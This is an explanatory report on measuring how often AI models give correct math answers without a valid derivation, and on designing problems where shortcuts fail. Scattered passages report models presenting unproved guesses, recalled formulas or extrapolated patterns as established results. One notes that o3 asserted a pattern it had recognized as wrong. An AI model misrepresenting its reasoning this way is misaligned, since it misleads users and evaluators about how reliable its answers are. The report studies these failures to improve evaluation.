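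Smaller judges did worse. A 4-billion-parameter model given the list of six flaws in its instructions scored about 0.55. Another model of the same size scored 0.69 after training and with a *rubric* for each problem, a list of what a sound solution must establish. The rubric plays the same role as the list of claims in an audit, but some of the improvement may come from the training. Even among solutions this judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives.

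These results are for competition problems. On research problems, a model judging a solution may accept a shortcut because it would have taken the same one. Its objections are safer to use than its approval, since an expert can check a specific objection quickly but would have to read the whole solution to confirm an approval.

### Questions to ask when there is no trace

If a model gives only an answer, an evaluator can ask follow-up questions. The replies show how the model can justify the answer now, which may differ from how it reached the answer.

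An evaluator can ask the model for a proof and audit it like any other solution, but a general request may only produce more text. When evaluators first gave Grok 4 the 2025 olympiad, many of its replies contained just a final answer. A different prompt made the replies longer and more like proofs, and the score rose from 12% to 21%, but no solution got more than 3 of 7 points. Asking for the part that the shortcut would have skipped is usually more revealing. In the snail problem, the evaluator could ask which cells Turbo should visit on the third attempt.

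Asking for a general formula tests whether the model's reasoning covers more than one case. The snail's board has one more row than columns, so the evaluator could ask for the answer on every board with N rows and N − 1 columns, where N is at least 3. The answer is 3 when N is at least 4, but it is 2 when N = 3, because that board has only one monster and two columns, and Turbo can try both columns. A model that has only memorized "3" will probably miss this exception.

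The most direct test is a variant of the problem in which the suspected assumption fails. If the model may have assumed that Turbo can always zigzag between two columns, an auditor can tell it that the two monsters are diagonally adjacent and ask whether a third attempt can still be certain to succeed, which it can't.

For the functional equation, the suspected assumption is that a pair that works must be the only one. Replacing g^(f(n))(n) and g(n+1) by 1 turns the equation into

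f^(g(n)+1)(n) = f(n+1) − 1.

The pair f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 still works, so a model that guesses and checks will probably submit it again. But steps 1 to 3 of the proof still give f(n) = n, and the equation then holds for every function g, so the correct answer is now f(n) = n with any g. The variant is no harder than the original for a solver who has the proof, so a model that gives the old answer probably didn't have the proof.

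One reply is weak evidence, because models vary from run to run, as Deep Think did on the snail problem. An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation, and audit the reasoning as well as the answers.

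## Estimating how often correct answers lack a valid derivation

An audit decides whether one solution is valid. To interpret a model's score on a whole test, an evaluator needs to know how common failures are among the answers that earned the score. The rate to estimate is

(correct answers without a valid derivation) ÷ (all correct answers).

The rate is the share of correct answers that lack a valid derivation. It excludes wrong answers because the model's score already does. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly and the rate is 25%, then 150 of the 600 answers lack a valid derivation. The model has therefore derived the answers to 45% of the problems, although its score is 60%.

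### Drawing the sample

Experts rarely have time to audit 600 solutions, but they can audit a random sample of those with correct answers. They should draw the sample before reading any solutions, because choosing ones that look suspicious would inflate the estimate. If 10 of 40 sampled solutions lack a valid derivation, the estimated rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. The interval contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of 25%, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/40).

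Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many audits. If 40 of 160 solutions fail, the interval runs from 19% to 32%. A sample of 40 with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* covers eight proofs audited by one person, and warns that this is too few for general claims. If two of eight proofs failed, the interval would run from 7% to 59%.

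Several answers to the same problem are not independent observations. Suppose the 40 answers are four attempts at each of ten problems, and the model uses the same method in all four attempts at a problem. The sample then has little more information than ten answers would, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 56%. Auditing one answer per problem avoids this. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three answers to each of 79 physics questions, so they resampled whole questions. A program draws 79 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all three answers to each and recalculates the result. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

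Auditors may be unable to judge some solutions, and excluding them hides part of the uncertainty. With 10 failures, 25 valid derivations and 5 undecided cases, the failure rate in the sample is between 25% and 37.5%.

Errors in the answer key also distort the rate, because they change which answers count as correct. Yeadon and colleagues found that the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. On such questions, a sound solution is marked wrong, and a flawed one that happens to match the key is counted as correct.

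### What counts as a failure

The rate also depends on the auditors' standard, as two solutions printed by Mang and colleagues show. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. Every two rounds return the point to its earlier position, so it also started at (−7, −1).

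One solution works backwards but counts each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undoes two rounds instead of six. It gets the right point only because both numbers are even. The other solution proves that two rounds cancel, draws the right conclusion, and then miscalculates a point in an unnecessary final check. Mang and colleagues list both as false positives, but the second solution's answer doesn't depend on the faulty check, so its derivation is valid. An evaluator who wants the rate of missing derivations should count only the first.

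### Rates for small models

In Mang and colleagues' comparison of human and AI judgments, annotators read 403 correct answers from the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers and judged 152 of them (38%) to be false positives. For a version trained with rewards for sound reasoning, they judged 153 of 457 correct answers (33%) to be false positives. Mang and colleagues also counted six kinds of flaw, but those counts show which flaws are common, not what share of solutions is flawed.

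The table combines the results for both versions of the model and shows how the rate varies between sets of competition problems. MATH500 includes many easier problems, and AMC 2023 comes from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Problem set | Correct answers | False positives according to people | False positives according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
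| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All four | 859 | 35% | 45% |

An overall rate therefore depends as much on the mix of problems as on the model. The same model would have looked considerably more reliable with more problems from MATH500 and fewer from OlympiadBench.

Gemini's judgments would have raised the overall rate by ten points and doubled the rate on MATH500. Its F1 score of 0.90 measures how well it recognizes sound solutions. It caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but 93 of the 388 it flagged were sound. Its F1 score for flawed solutions is therefore about 0.85. False alarms inflate the estimated rate most where most solutions are sound, as on MATH500.

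*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates, based on 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 50% for Mistral-7B, 55% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes the product as 12 instead of 16. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct.

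These rates are weak evidence about advanced mathematics, because the tasks were school-level word problems, science questions, and factual questions that require combining several sources. Three AI judges gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A five-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.8 and passes, even if that step is essential to the derivation. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, as does an essentially sound four-step solution with two steps marked 0.5 for minor faults. Advani's agreement figure compares the judges with one another, not with human experts.

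On the word problems alone, the judges considered 55% of correct answers flawed, while people rejected only 14% on MATH500, even though most of its problems are harder. Both the models and the grading standards differed, and Gemini's results on MATH500 show that using an AI judge can by itself double the measured rate of flawed answers.

### A set chosen for its false positives

To see whether larger models have the same problem, Mang and colleagues built a challenge set of 32 questions. They gave the small model 32 attempts at each candidate question and kept the questions it answered correctly at least once but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models from 2025 then answered each question once, and people read the solutions.

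| Model | Correct answers | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

Claude Sonnet 4 found a pair by trial, reported that some other values didn't work, and concluded that there was only one. The conclusion is correct, but testing some values can't rule out the infinitely many pairs it didn't try. A short proof uses the fact that x + y is at least 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and the product of these bounds is 32ab. All three must be equalities, which requires 2a = 1 and b = 1.

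Another question is about the last digit of the sum of the 2023rd row in a triangle of numbers. Each row begins and ends with 1, and each remaining entry is 1 more than the sum of the two above it. The row sums begin 1, 2, 5, 12, 27. Gemini and Claude found that a function U, presumably the last digit of the row sum, has the same value at 21 as at 1, and wrote, without proof, that it repeats from there. One match doesn't prove that the values repeat. The sums of rows 2 and 4 both end in 2, but the sums of the rows that follow them, 3 and 5, end in 5 and 7.

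But the claim is true, and the gap is easy to fill. If S(n) is the sum of row n, then S(n+1) = 2S(n) + n − 1, so the last digits of S(n) and n determine the last digit of the next sum. Both digits are the same for n = 21 as for n = 1, so the pattern repeats every 20 rows. An auditor who counts only missing ideas as failures would pass a solution that states this rule, but one who requires every step would fail it.

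The challenge set overstates the general rate because the selection favours questions with a shortcut that works. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 problems have such a shortcut. A model that takes it on 20 of them, and answers everything else with a valid derivation, has a rate of 40% on the 50 problems and 2% on the whole test. The small model's own attempts on the chosen questions have a rate of 100% because of how the questions were selected.

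The set allows a rough comparison of models on questions known to be vulnerable. For GPT-5, 4 of 29 gives an interval of about 6% to 31%. Mang and colleagues note that o4-mini often left out steps, which may have raised its count. Rates can be higher on other problems. IneqMath's AI judges rejected 29% of GPT-5's correct answers to olympiad inequalities, twice GPT-5's rate on the challenge set.

### IMProofBench's two scores

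Subtracting a model's proof score from its final-answer score on the same benchmark does not give the false-positive rate. For example, in the latest version of IMProofBench, which has 77 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and gave complete proofs for 49% of the tasks, but its false-positive rate is not the 26-percentage-point difference.

The arithmetic would also be wrong. Suppose both scores came from the same 100 questions, with every answer and every proof marked either right or wrong. At most 49 of the 75 correct answers could have a complete proof, so at least 26 of the 75, or 35%, would lack one. The share would be higher, up to 51 of 75, or 68%, if some of the complete proofs belonged to questions with wrong final answers, perhaps because of a slip in the last calculation.

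In fact the two scores differ in several respects:

- **Questions.** The 75% comes from the 45 problems with both kinds of score, while the 49% covers all 77 tasks. On the full set of follow-up questions, GPT-5.4 scored 84%, so a different choice of questions would have made the gap 35 points.
- **Scoring.** Follow-up answers earn partial credit, with weights that the problem's author chooses. A proof counts only if it gets 3 out of 3. Where a grade is missing, Schmitt and colleagues fill it in with a statistical estimate based on the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model.
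- **Requirements.** The main task is usually more general than the follow-up questions. In the stable-graph problem, a program that lists every graph of genus 8 establishes that N(8) is 114. The model then has a valid derivation of that answer even if it never finds the general formula.

The correlation of 0.51 between the two kinds of score doesn't give the rate either, because correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. If every proof score were half the answer score, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation of 0.51 means that differences in the final-answer scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the proof grades (0.51² is 0.26).

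Schmitt and colleagues report the graders' yes-or-no marks for results and logic separately. Someone with the individual grades could make a direct estimate by counting how many of the solutions with correct results have an invalid argument.

### Measurements on more recent models

Yeadon and colleagues come closer to a direct estimate. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, and 154 of the 237 answers were correct. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 22%.

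However, a solution with a false step is not the same as one without a valid derivation. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, so they passed many of the unjustified steps that an audit would record. They also counted false steps that may not have affected the answer. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. In 79% of the cases that both reviews covered, they agreed on whether there was an error. For 16 of the 24 solutions, the lead author had to decide the label.

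In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts instead of false steps. They gave eleven models competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three AI judges voted on whether each solution used a search, a guess or a remembered answer in place of the reasoning the question was meant to test. The share of correct answers that used such a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%.

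Some of these solutions also fail an ordinary audit. One problem is to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519 without proving the formula.

Other shortcuts are valid derivations. One question gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, the match proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut because the model didn't use the intended number theory.

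They also accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference value, so 2,100 would count as correct if the answer were 2,112. A rough estimate can therefore be counted as a correct answer reached by a shortcut, although a typical mathematics test would have marked it wrong.

#### Correcting for the judges' errors

To check the AI judges, experts labelled 300 solutions. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts confirmed and flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their measured rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow, because clean solutions may greatly outnumber shortcuts, and false flags could then outnumber missed shortcuts. If 100 of 1,000 correct answers used shortcuts, judges with these error rates would flag 61 of those 100 and 153 of the 900 clean ones. The measured rate would be 21%, about twice the true rate. Such judges would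 overstate any true rate below about 30% and understate any rate above it.

The figure of 17% is itself doubtful, because the 300 solutions weren't a random sample. An earlier AI judge had sorted the solutions, and Ren and colleagues deliberately gave the experts more flagged ones than a random sample would contain. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, as long as the estimate then weights each group by its real size. The experts found shortcuts in 63% of the solutions the earlier judge had flagged and in 21% of those it had passed. If that judge flags 200 of 1,000 solutions, the corrected estimate is about 29%:

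(0.63 × 200 + 0.21 × 800) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.29.

More than half of the estimated shortcuts are among the solutions the judge passed, so experts have to sample those as well.

For the three models whose solutions the experts read, this correction raised the estimate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 13% to 22% in physics. But these figures include solutions with wrong answers. Ren and colleagues don't give a corrected rate for correct answers alone, so the 21.0% for GPT-5.5 could be too high or too low.

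The rates also differ between tests, so a rate from one can't be assumed to hold for another. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the judges found shortcuts in 2.2% of those to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models don't always have lower rates. The rate fell from 50% to 20% over three versions of Claude Opus, then rose to 35% with Opus 4.8.

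#### The newest models

None of these measurements gives the rate directly for research-level mathematics, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Newer tests often still grade only the final answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The test converts formulas into numerical answers that are hard to guess, so a correct answer is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show whether the steps were justified. Even if experts audited all 49 solutions and found a valid derivation in each, the rate of correct answers without one could still be as high as 7% on similar problems.

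Experts can measure the rate on a particular test without sampling error by auditing every correct answer. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is small enough for this, since GPT-6 Astra gave only about forty correct answers there. The Ramanujan Challenge's organizers graded more than three times as many written proofs.

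## Writing problems on which these shortcuts fail

Auditing each solution takes expert time. A problem's author can save some of that time by writing the problem so that a shortcut leads to a wrong answer, which a program can detect without reading the solution.

### Answers that are hard to guess

FrontierMath requires that a random guess have less than a 1% chance of being right, according to Best of AI's *new secret math benchmark stumps ai models and phds alike*, a summary of a press report. Problem writers can meet this requirement by asking for a large integer or a complicated expression. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which presents a physics benchmark with rules partly inspired by FrontierMath's, lists large integers, numbers with several decimals, and formulas that depend on the dimension as answers that are hard to guess.

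Many older problems would fail such a rule. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorts 7,399 problems from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, by the form of their answers. About a quarter have small-integer answers, which a random small integer matches 4.76% of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how developers filtered questions for training a language model, lists other warning signs. The wording may offer a short list of candidates, the quantity may have only a few possible values (such as the rank of a matrix), or the answer may be an unusually common one, such as 0, 1 or π.

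A 1% chance of guessing correctly is less safe when a model gets several attempts, since 20 independent guesses will include a correct one 18% of the time. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) ran three models 20 times on each of the 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions by this standard, but it answered 19 of them correctly in at most three of the 20 attempts. An auditor should check those 19 first, though they may all have valid derivations.

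Under the Leipzig rule, a reader who guesses several times without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. Contributors sometimes found this hard to achieve because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

Requiring a very long answer prevents only blind guessing. A solver who extrapolates can calculate a 14-digit answer from a fitted formula as easily as a two-digit one.

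The form of the answer may affect how often models take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, and in 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although PHYBench is among the hardest sets they used. They suggest that the rates differ because integers are easier to search for and check than symbolic formulas. The two sets also differ in subject, so this is only a possible explanation.

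### A card problem, from draft to final version

Suppose an author drafts this question: "A machine rearranges a deck of 25 cards in the same way on every pass, and two passes always restore the original order. How many such rearrangements are there, counting the one that moves nothing?" The answer is 95,680,443,760,576, which nobody is likely to guess.

A program can list all 3,628,800 rearrangements of ten cards, so a model can count the cases from 1 to 10 cards:

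1, 2, 4, 10, 26, 76, 232, 764, 2,620, 9,496.

These values satisfy a(n) = a(n−1) + (n−1)·a(n−2). Fitting a recurrence of this form uses seven values and leaves three to test it. The OEIS also lists the sequence. Running the recurrence up to n = 25 gives the right answer without deriving the recurrence from the fact that the last card either stays where it is or swaps places with one of the other n − 1.

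The author then changes "two passes" to "46 passes". Any rearrangement splits the cards into cycles, in which each card moves to the next one's place. A cycle returns to its starting order after 46 passes exactly when its length divides 46, so the possible lengths are 1, 2, 23 and 46. With fewer than 23 cards, only lengths 1 and 2 fit, so the count is the same as in the draft. The ten values above and the next twelve are therefore still correct, but the recurrence fails at 23 cards. Nobody can find this failure by listing rearrangements, because 23 cards can be rearranged in about 2.6 × 10²² ways.

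The new answer is still easy to prove:

1. Without a cycle of 23 cards, the count is the old answer, 95,680,443,760,576.
2. With one, there are 300 ways to choose its 23 cards and 22! ways to arrange them in a cycle. The other two cards either stay or swap. This gives 300 × 22! × 2 = 674,400,436,666,564,608,000,000.
3. The total is 674,400,436,762,245,051,760,576.

A model that extends the ten values now submits a number that is too small by a factor of about seven billion.

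After this change, the author can't check the answer by listing rearrangements either, but can test the reasoning on a smaller version. If six passes restore a deck of five cards, the possible cycle lengths are 1, 2 and 3, and the same reasoning gives 26 + 10 × 2 × 2 = 66. A program can confirm this by listing all 120 rearrangements.

A model can use smaller versions too. With 6, 10 and 14 passes and decks of 5, 7 and 9 cards, the counts exceed those in the draft by 40, 1,008 and 51,840, which equal 5!/3, 7!/5 and 9!/7. Continuing the pattern to 46 passes and 25 cards gives 25!/23, the number in step 2. A model could still reach the right answer by extrapolating from both the number of passes and the number of cards.

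Epoch AI says it designs FrontierMath's problems to resist extrapolation, but that models can be quite good at extrapolating, as Deep Think was on the stack-sorting problem. Stronger models may also benefit more from shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models took shortcuts more often when stuck, but that stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to lead to a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions were correct more often with shortcuts than without them, while only 7% of GPT-4.1's solutions with shortcuts were correct.

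### Blocking the other routes

**Numerical recognition.** The integral of 1/(1 + x⁴) from 0 to infinity is π/(2√2), which a search with π and a few square roots finds at once. Changing the power to 7 gives π/(7 sin(π/7)), about 1.0344, and few lists of constants include sin(π/7). But a solver who divides the integral by π gets a root of a degree-6 polynomial whose integer coefficients have at most six digits. By Bailey and Broadhurst's rule, finding that polynomial takes 42 digits of the quotient, or about 48 in practice, which a computer can calculate quickly.

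Adding a final step to hide the constant, such as asking for the cosine of the integral, gives little protection because a search program can also try the inverse cosine. Asking for six decimals is worse, because numerical integration is then enough. The best protection is to ask for a quantity that is very slow to compute, though the problem's author then can't easily check the closed form numerically. A test can also restrict the form of the answer, as HorizonMath does by banning fitted constants.

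Authors can hide a known sequence in a similar way. One Leipzig question asks for the number of pairs of permutations of length 30 in which one belongs to a family defined by stack sorting and the other is exactly ten block swaps away. The number of permutations ten block swaps away is the same from every starting point, so the answer is the product of two counts. Searching the OEIS for the product would be unlikely to find either count. But a solver who notices the product can work on each factor separately, and at least one of five models answered the question in a single attempt.

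One such problem is to find the largest value of x²y + y²z + z²x for non-negative x, y and z that add up to 3. Assuming by symmetry that the maximum occurs at x = y = z = 1 gives 3, but (2, 1, 0) gives 4. To prove that 4 is the maximum, we can assume y is the middle value, because cycling the variables doesn't change the sum. Then z(y − x)(y − z) ≤ 0, so y²z + z²x ≤ yz² + xyz. The sum is therefore at most y(x² + xz + z²), which is at most y(x + z)². Since y and x + z add up to 3, this is at most 4.

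Guessing a symmetrical solution fails on this question, but a program that tries a grid of values will quickly find 4. To prevent that too, the author needs a problem with too many configurations to search, like the olympiad tiling problem. It is then harder to prove that nothing beats the asymmetrical optimum.

**Probabilistic heuristics.** A number is *squarefree* if no square larger than 1 divides it, and the proportion of such numbers is 6/π², about 0.608. Treating the squarefreeness of n and n + 4 as independent gives 0.608², or about 0.370, as the proportion of n for which both are squarefree. The two events are not independent, because 4 divides either both numbers or neither, and the square of an odd prime never divides both. The correct proportion is 3/4 times the product of 1 − 2/q² over all odd primes q, or about 0.484.

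The author can prove this, because the squares of primes above any bound y affect at most a proportion 2 × (sum of 1/q² for q > y) of all n, and this bound tends to zero as y grows. But requiring a proof rules out most questions of this kind about primes. The correction also catches only careless solvers. A solver who treats 4 correctly but multiplies the factors without the bound on large primes gets full marks for an incomplete derivation.

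To make recall fail, a problem's author can break one condition of a familiar theorem. Pick's theorem gives the area of a polygon whose corners are grid points as I + B/2 − 1, where I is the number of grid points inside and B the number on the boundary. The polygon must have no holes. Cutting a 2 × 2 square from the middle of a 4 × 4 square leaves a region with 24 boundary points and none inside, so the formula would give 11, but the area is 16 − 4 = 12. However, someone has often proved a more general result too, and a model may recall that instead. For polygons with holes, the general formula adds 1 for each hole.

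These examples are small, and finding equivalents at research level is much harder. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports, from experience helping to choose problems for competitions with numerical answers, that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write in that format. Others who write such problems reported the same.

### Pairs of problems

A problem with a trap is more informative when paired with a version that lacks the trap. If a model correctly finds the area of a region without a hole but gives 11 for the region with one, it probably applied Pick's theorem without checking its condition. A wrong answer to the second problem alone could have many causes.

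*SenseMath* (2026) uses such pairs for arithmetic. Each pair has one version of a problem where a particular mental shortcut works and a control version where it doesn't. When a model writes new pairs, a program checks both answers and confirms that the shortcut works only in the intended version. A program can do this because the shortcuts are simple. For advanced problems, an expert has to decide whether the shortcut fails.

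Other benchmarks alter existing problems. MATH-Perturb changes them so that the original solution no longer applies, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). *BrokenMath* (2025) turns competition problems into plausible false statements and asks models to prove them. An olympiad medallist reviewed each altered statement and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to spot, leaving 504 problems.

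*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a method that puts the old answer in the question and asks for one of the original numbers. Reversing the two-pass card problem might give "There are 9,496 such rearrangements. How many cards are in the deck?" A model that has memorized 9,496 can't answer by repeating it. However, the answer is now 10, which is easier to guess, and a model can find it immediately by counting small cases. Reversal is therefore useful against recall but can make other shortcuts easier.

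### Testing a draft before release

Authors can try the shortcuts on a draft. For extrapolation, they can give a model the small cases without the problem statement and ask for the value at the required size. The ten card counts lead to the correct answer for two passes, so that draft fails the test. For 46 passes, the same ten counts lead to a wrong answer.

Models seem prone to this mistake. In a task from *CogGym* (2026), people and models saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of the eleven people thought so, but three leading models said yes in every run, because all the numbers are odd. The researchers selected this case because people and models disagreed clearly, so it isn't typical. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes asserted a pattern in a number series even when it had recognized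 that the pattern was wrong.

To test for guessing and recall, the author can ask a model for the answer without any reasoning. The author needs roughly 300 independent attempts, all failures, to confirm that the chance of a correct answer is below 1%. If the chance were exactly 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time.

Problem writers can also test a draft problem on a model with and without a ban on shortcuts. If the model solves it only when shortcuts are allowed, the writer should look for a shortcut. Ren and colleagues wrote instructions that forbid unsupported answers and let the model say it cannot solve the problem rigorously. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest version cut the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined to answer 27.3% of the time. Correct answers without a shortcut fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, but this drop suggests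 that the ban also stops some sound solutions, so the test can raise false alarms.

Authors should also repeat each test, because a model that fails to solve a draft question on one attempt may solve it on the next. In Leipzig, GPT-5.5 solved 27 questions in all 20 attempts, 25 in none, and the other 48 in only some.

An author can work out in advance what wrong answer each shortcut would give and check submissions for it. In the card problem, anyone who submits 95,680,443,760,576 has almost certainly extended the old pattern. If several attempts agree on an answer that is neither the author's nor the result of a known shortcut, the author should recheck the answer key.

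The Leipzig organizers tested each draft on five models and accepted it only if at most three answered correctly. This filters for difficulty, but a question that three models solved by a shortcut would still pass. The models also couldn't run code, so the test couldn't reveal shortcuts that need a program. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the 100 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The difference may not be due to extrapolation, since the run with code also used a higher effort setting, and without code the model often ran out of tokens before answering. Even so, authors should test drafts with the same tools that models will have in the real test.

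### Errors in the problems themselves

A more elaborate trap gives the author more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the deck in the card problem grows to 50 cards, so that two cycles of 23 fit. Choosing 23 cards for one cycle and 23 of the remaining 27 for the other counts every pair of cycles twice, so the result must be halved. Forgetting to halve it makes the answer key wrong, and no program can catch the error by listing all the rearrangements of 50 cards. The error can be caught in the smaller version with six passes and six cards, where the correct count is 396 but leaving out the halving gives 436.

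If the author had extended the ten values to get the key for 46 passes, the key would even reward the shortcut.

Errors can be common in difficult problems, as in FrontierMath. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the problem statement for the other was wrong. Epoch also corrected a public sample problem after finding that several models had correctly answered the question as printed, which wasn't the question its author had intended.

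A much larger correction followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch released version 2 in June:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

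Errors were about as common in Tier 4 problems as in the others, but Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others. This suggests that errors in the hardest problems were more difficult to fix, although the numbers are small. The totals don't show how many errors came from attempts to block shortcuts.

With so many problems changed, scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that version 2 showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Some of that increase may come from correct answers that counted as wrong under the old key.

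Stump and colleagues' Leipzig questions also needed corrections. A language model flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, which led the authors to revise 12 questions and remove 3. During the later test runs, the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

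## Requiring a checked derivation in tests and in training

A trap catches only the shortcuts that the problem's author foresaw. A test can instead require the derivation and check it in one of three main ways: experts grade the written solution, an AI model judges it against a rubric for that problem, or the solver writes the proof in Lean.

An expert, an AI judge and Lean would respond differently to Deep Think's plan for the snail problem, which never describes the third attempt. An expert would ask for the missing description. An AI judge would look for it if the rubric listed it. Lean would report an error at the missing step, because it accepts no step without a proof.

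| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Unjustified steps, false citations, uncredited ideas | Errors that a quick reading overlooks | Specialists' time for every solution |
| AI judge with a rubric | Omissions that the rubric lists | Flaws outside the rubric or too subtle for the judge | A rubric for every problem, then little per solution |
| Lean proof | Every unproved step | A formal statement that differs from the question | Writing the statement and the proof in Lean |

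### Expert grading in First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment with no official grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers soon found that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check. OpenAI (2026) at first thought its own proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians discussed the proof.

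For the June round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and brought 30 referees together for two days. That allowed an average of about a day and a half of one referee's time for each of the 39 solutions. Howlett reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, so the referees may have missed errors that a slower reading would find.

Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to count a flaw as minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. Solutions with only minor flaws passed, and a correct solution could not fail because of poor writing or citations.

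ProofCouncil, the best system, solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how one counts a borderline case. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' paper, counts six, while First Proof's later figures imply seven. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside it, solved four or five on its own for $117. The four systems solved seven different problems between them, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this combined total is not a 70% score for any one system.

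Experts can also grade work on a question that has no answer key because nobody has fully answered it. In one June problem, non-negative weights add up to 1 and each is kept with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. The contributors had proved this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the claim for p = 1/k with any positive integer k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The referees judged this work correct and partly new.

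In October, First Proof introduced a penalty for wrong proofs. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank page or an admitted partial result scored 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Tests that check only the final answer usually don't deduct points for a wrong guess.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each system, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind them:

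| System | Models it uses | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege submitted only five solutions and left the other problems blank. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, so adding software around a model doesn't always help.

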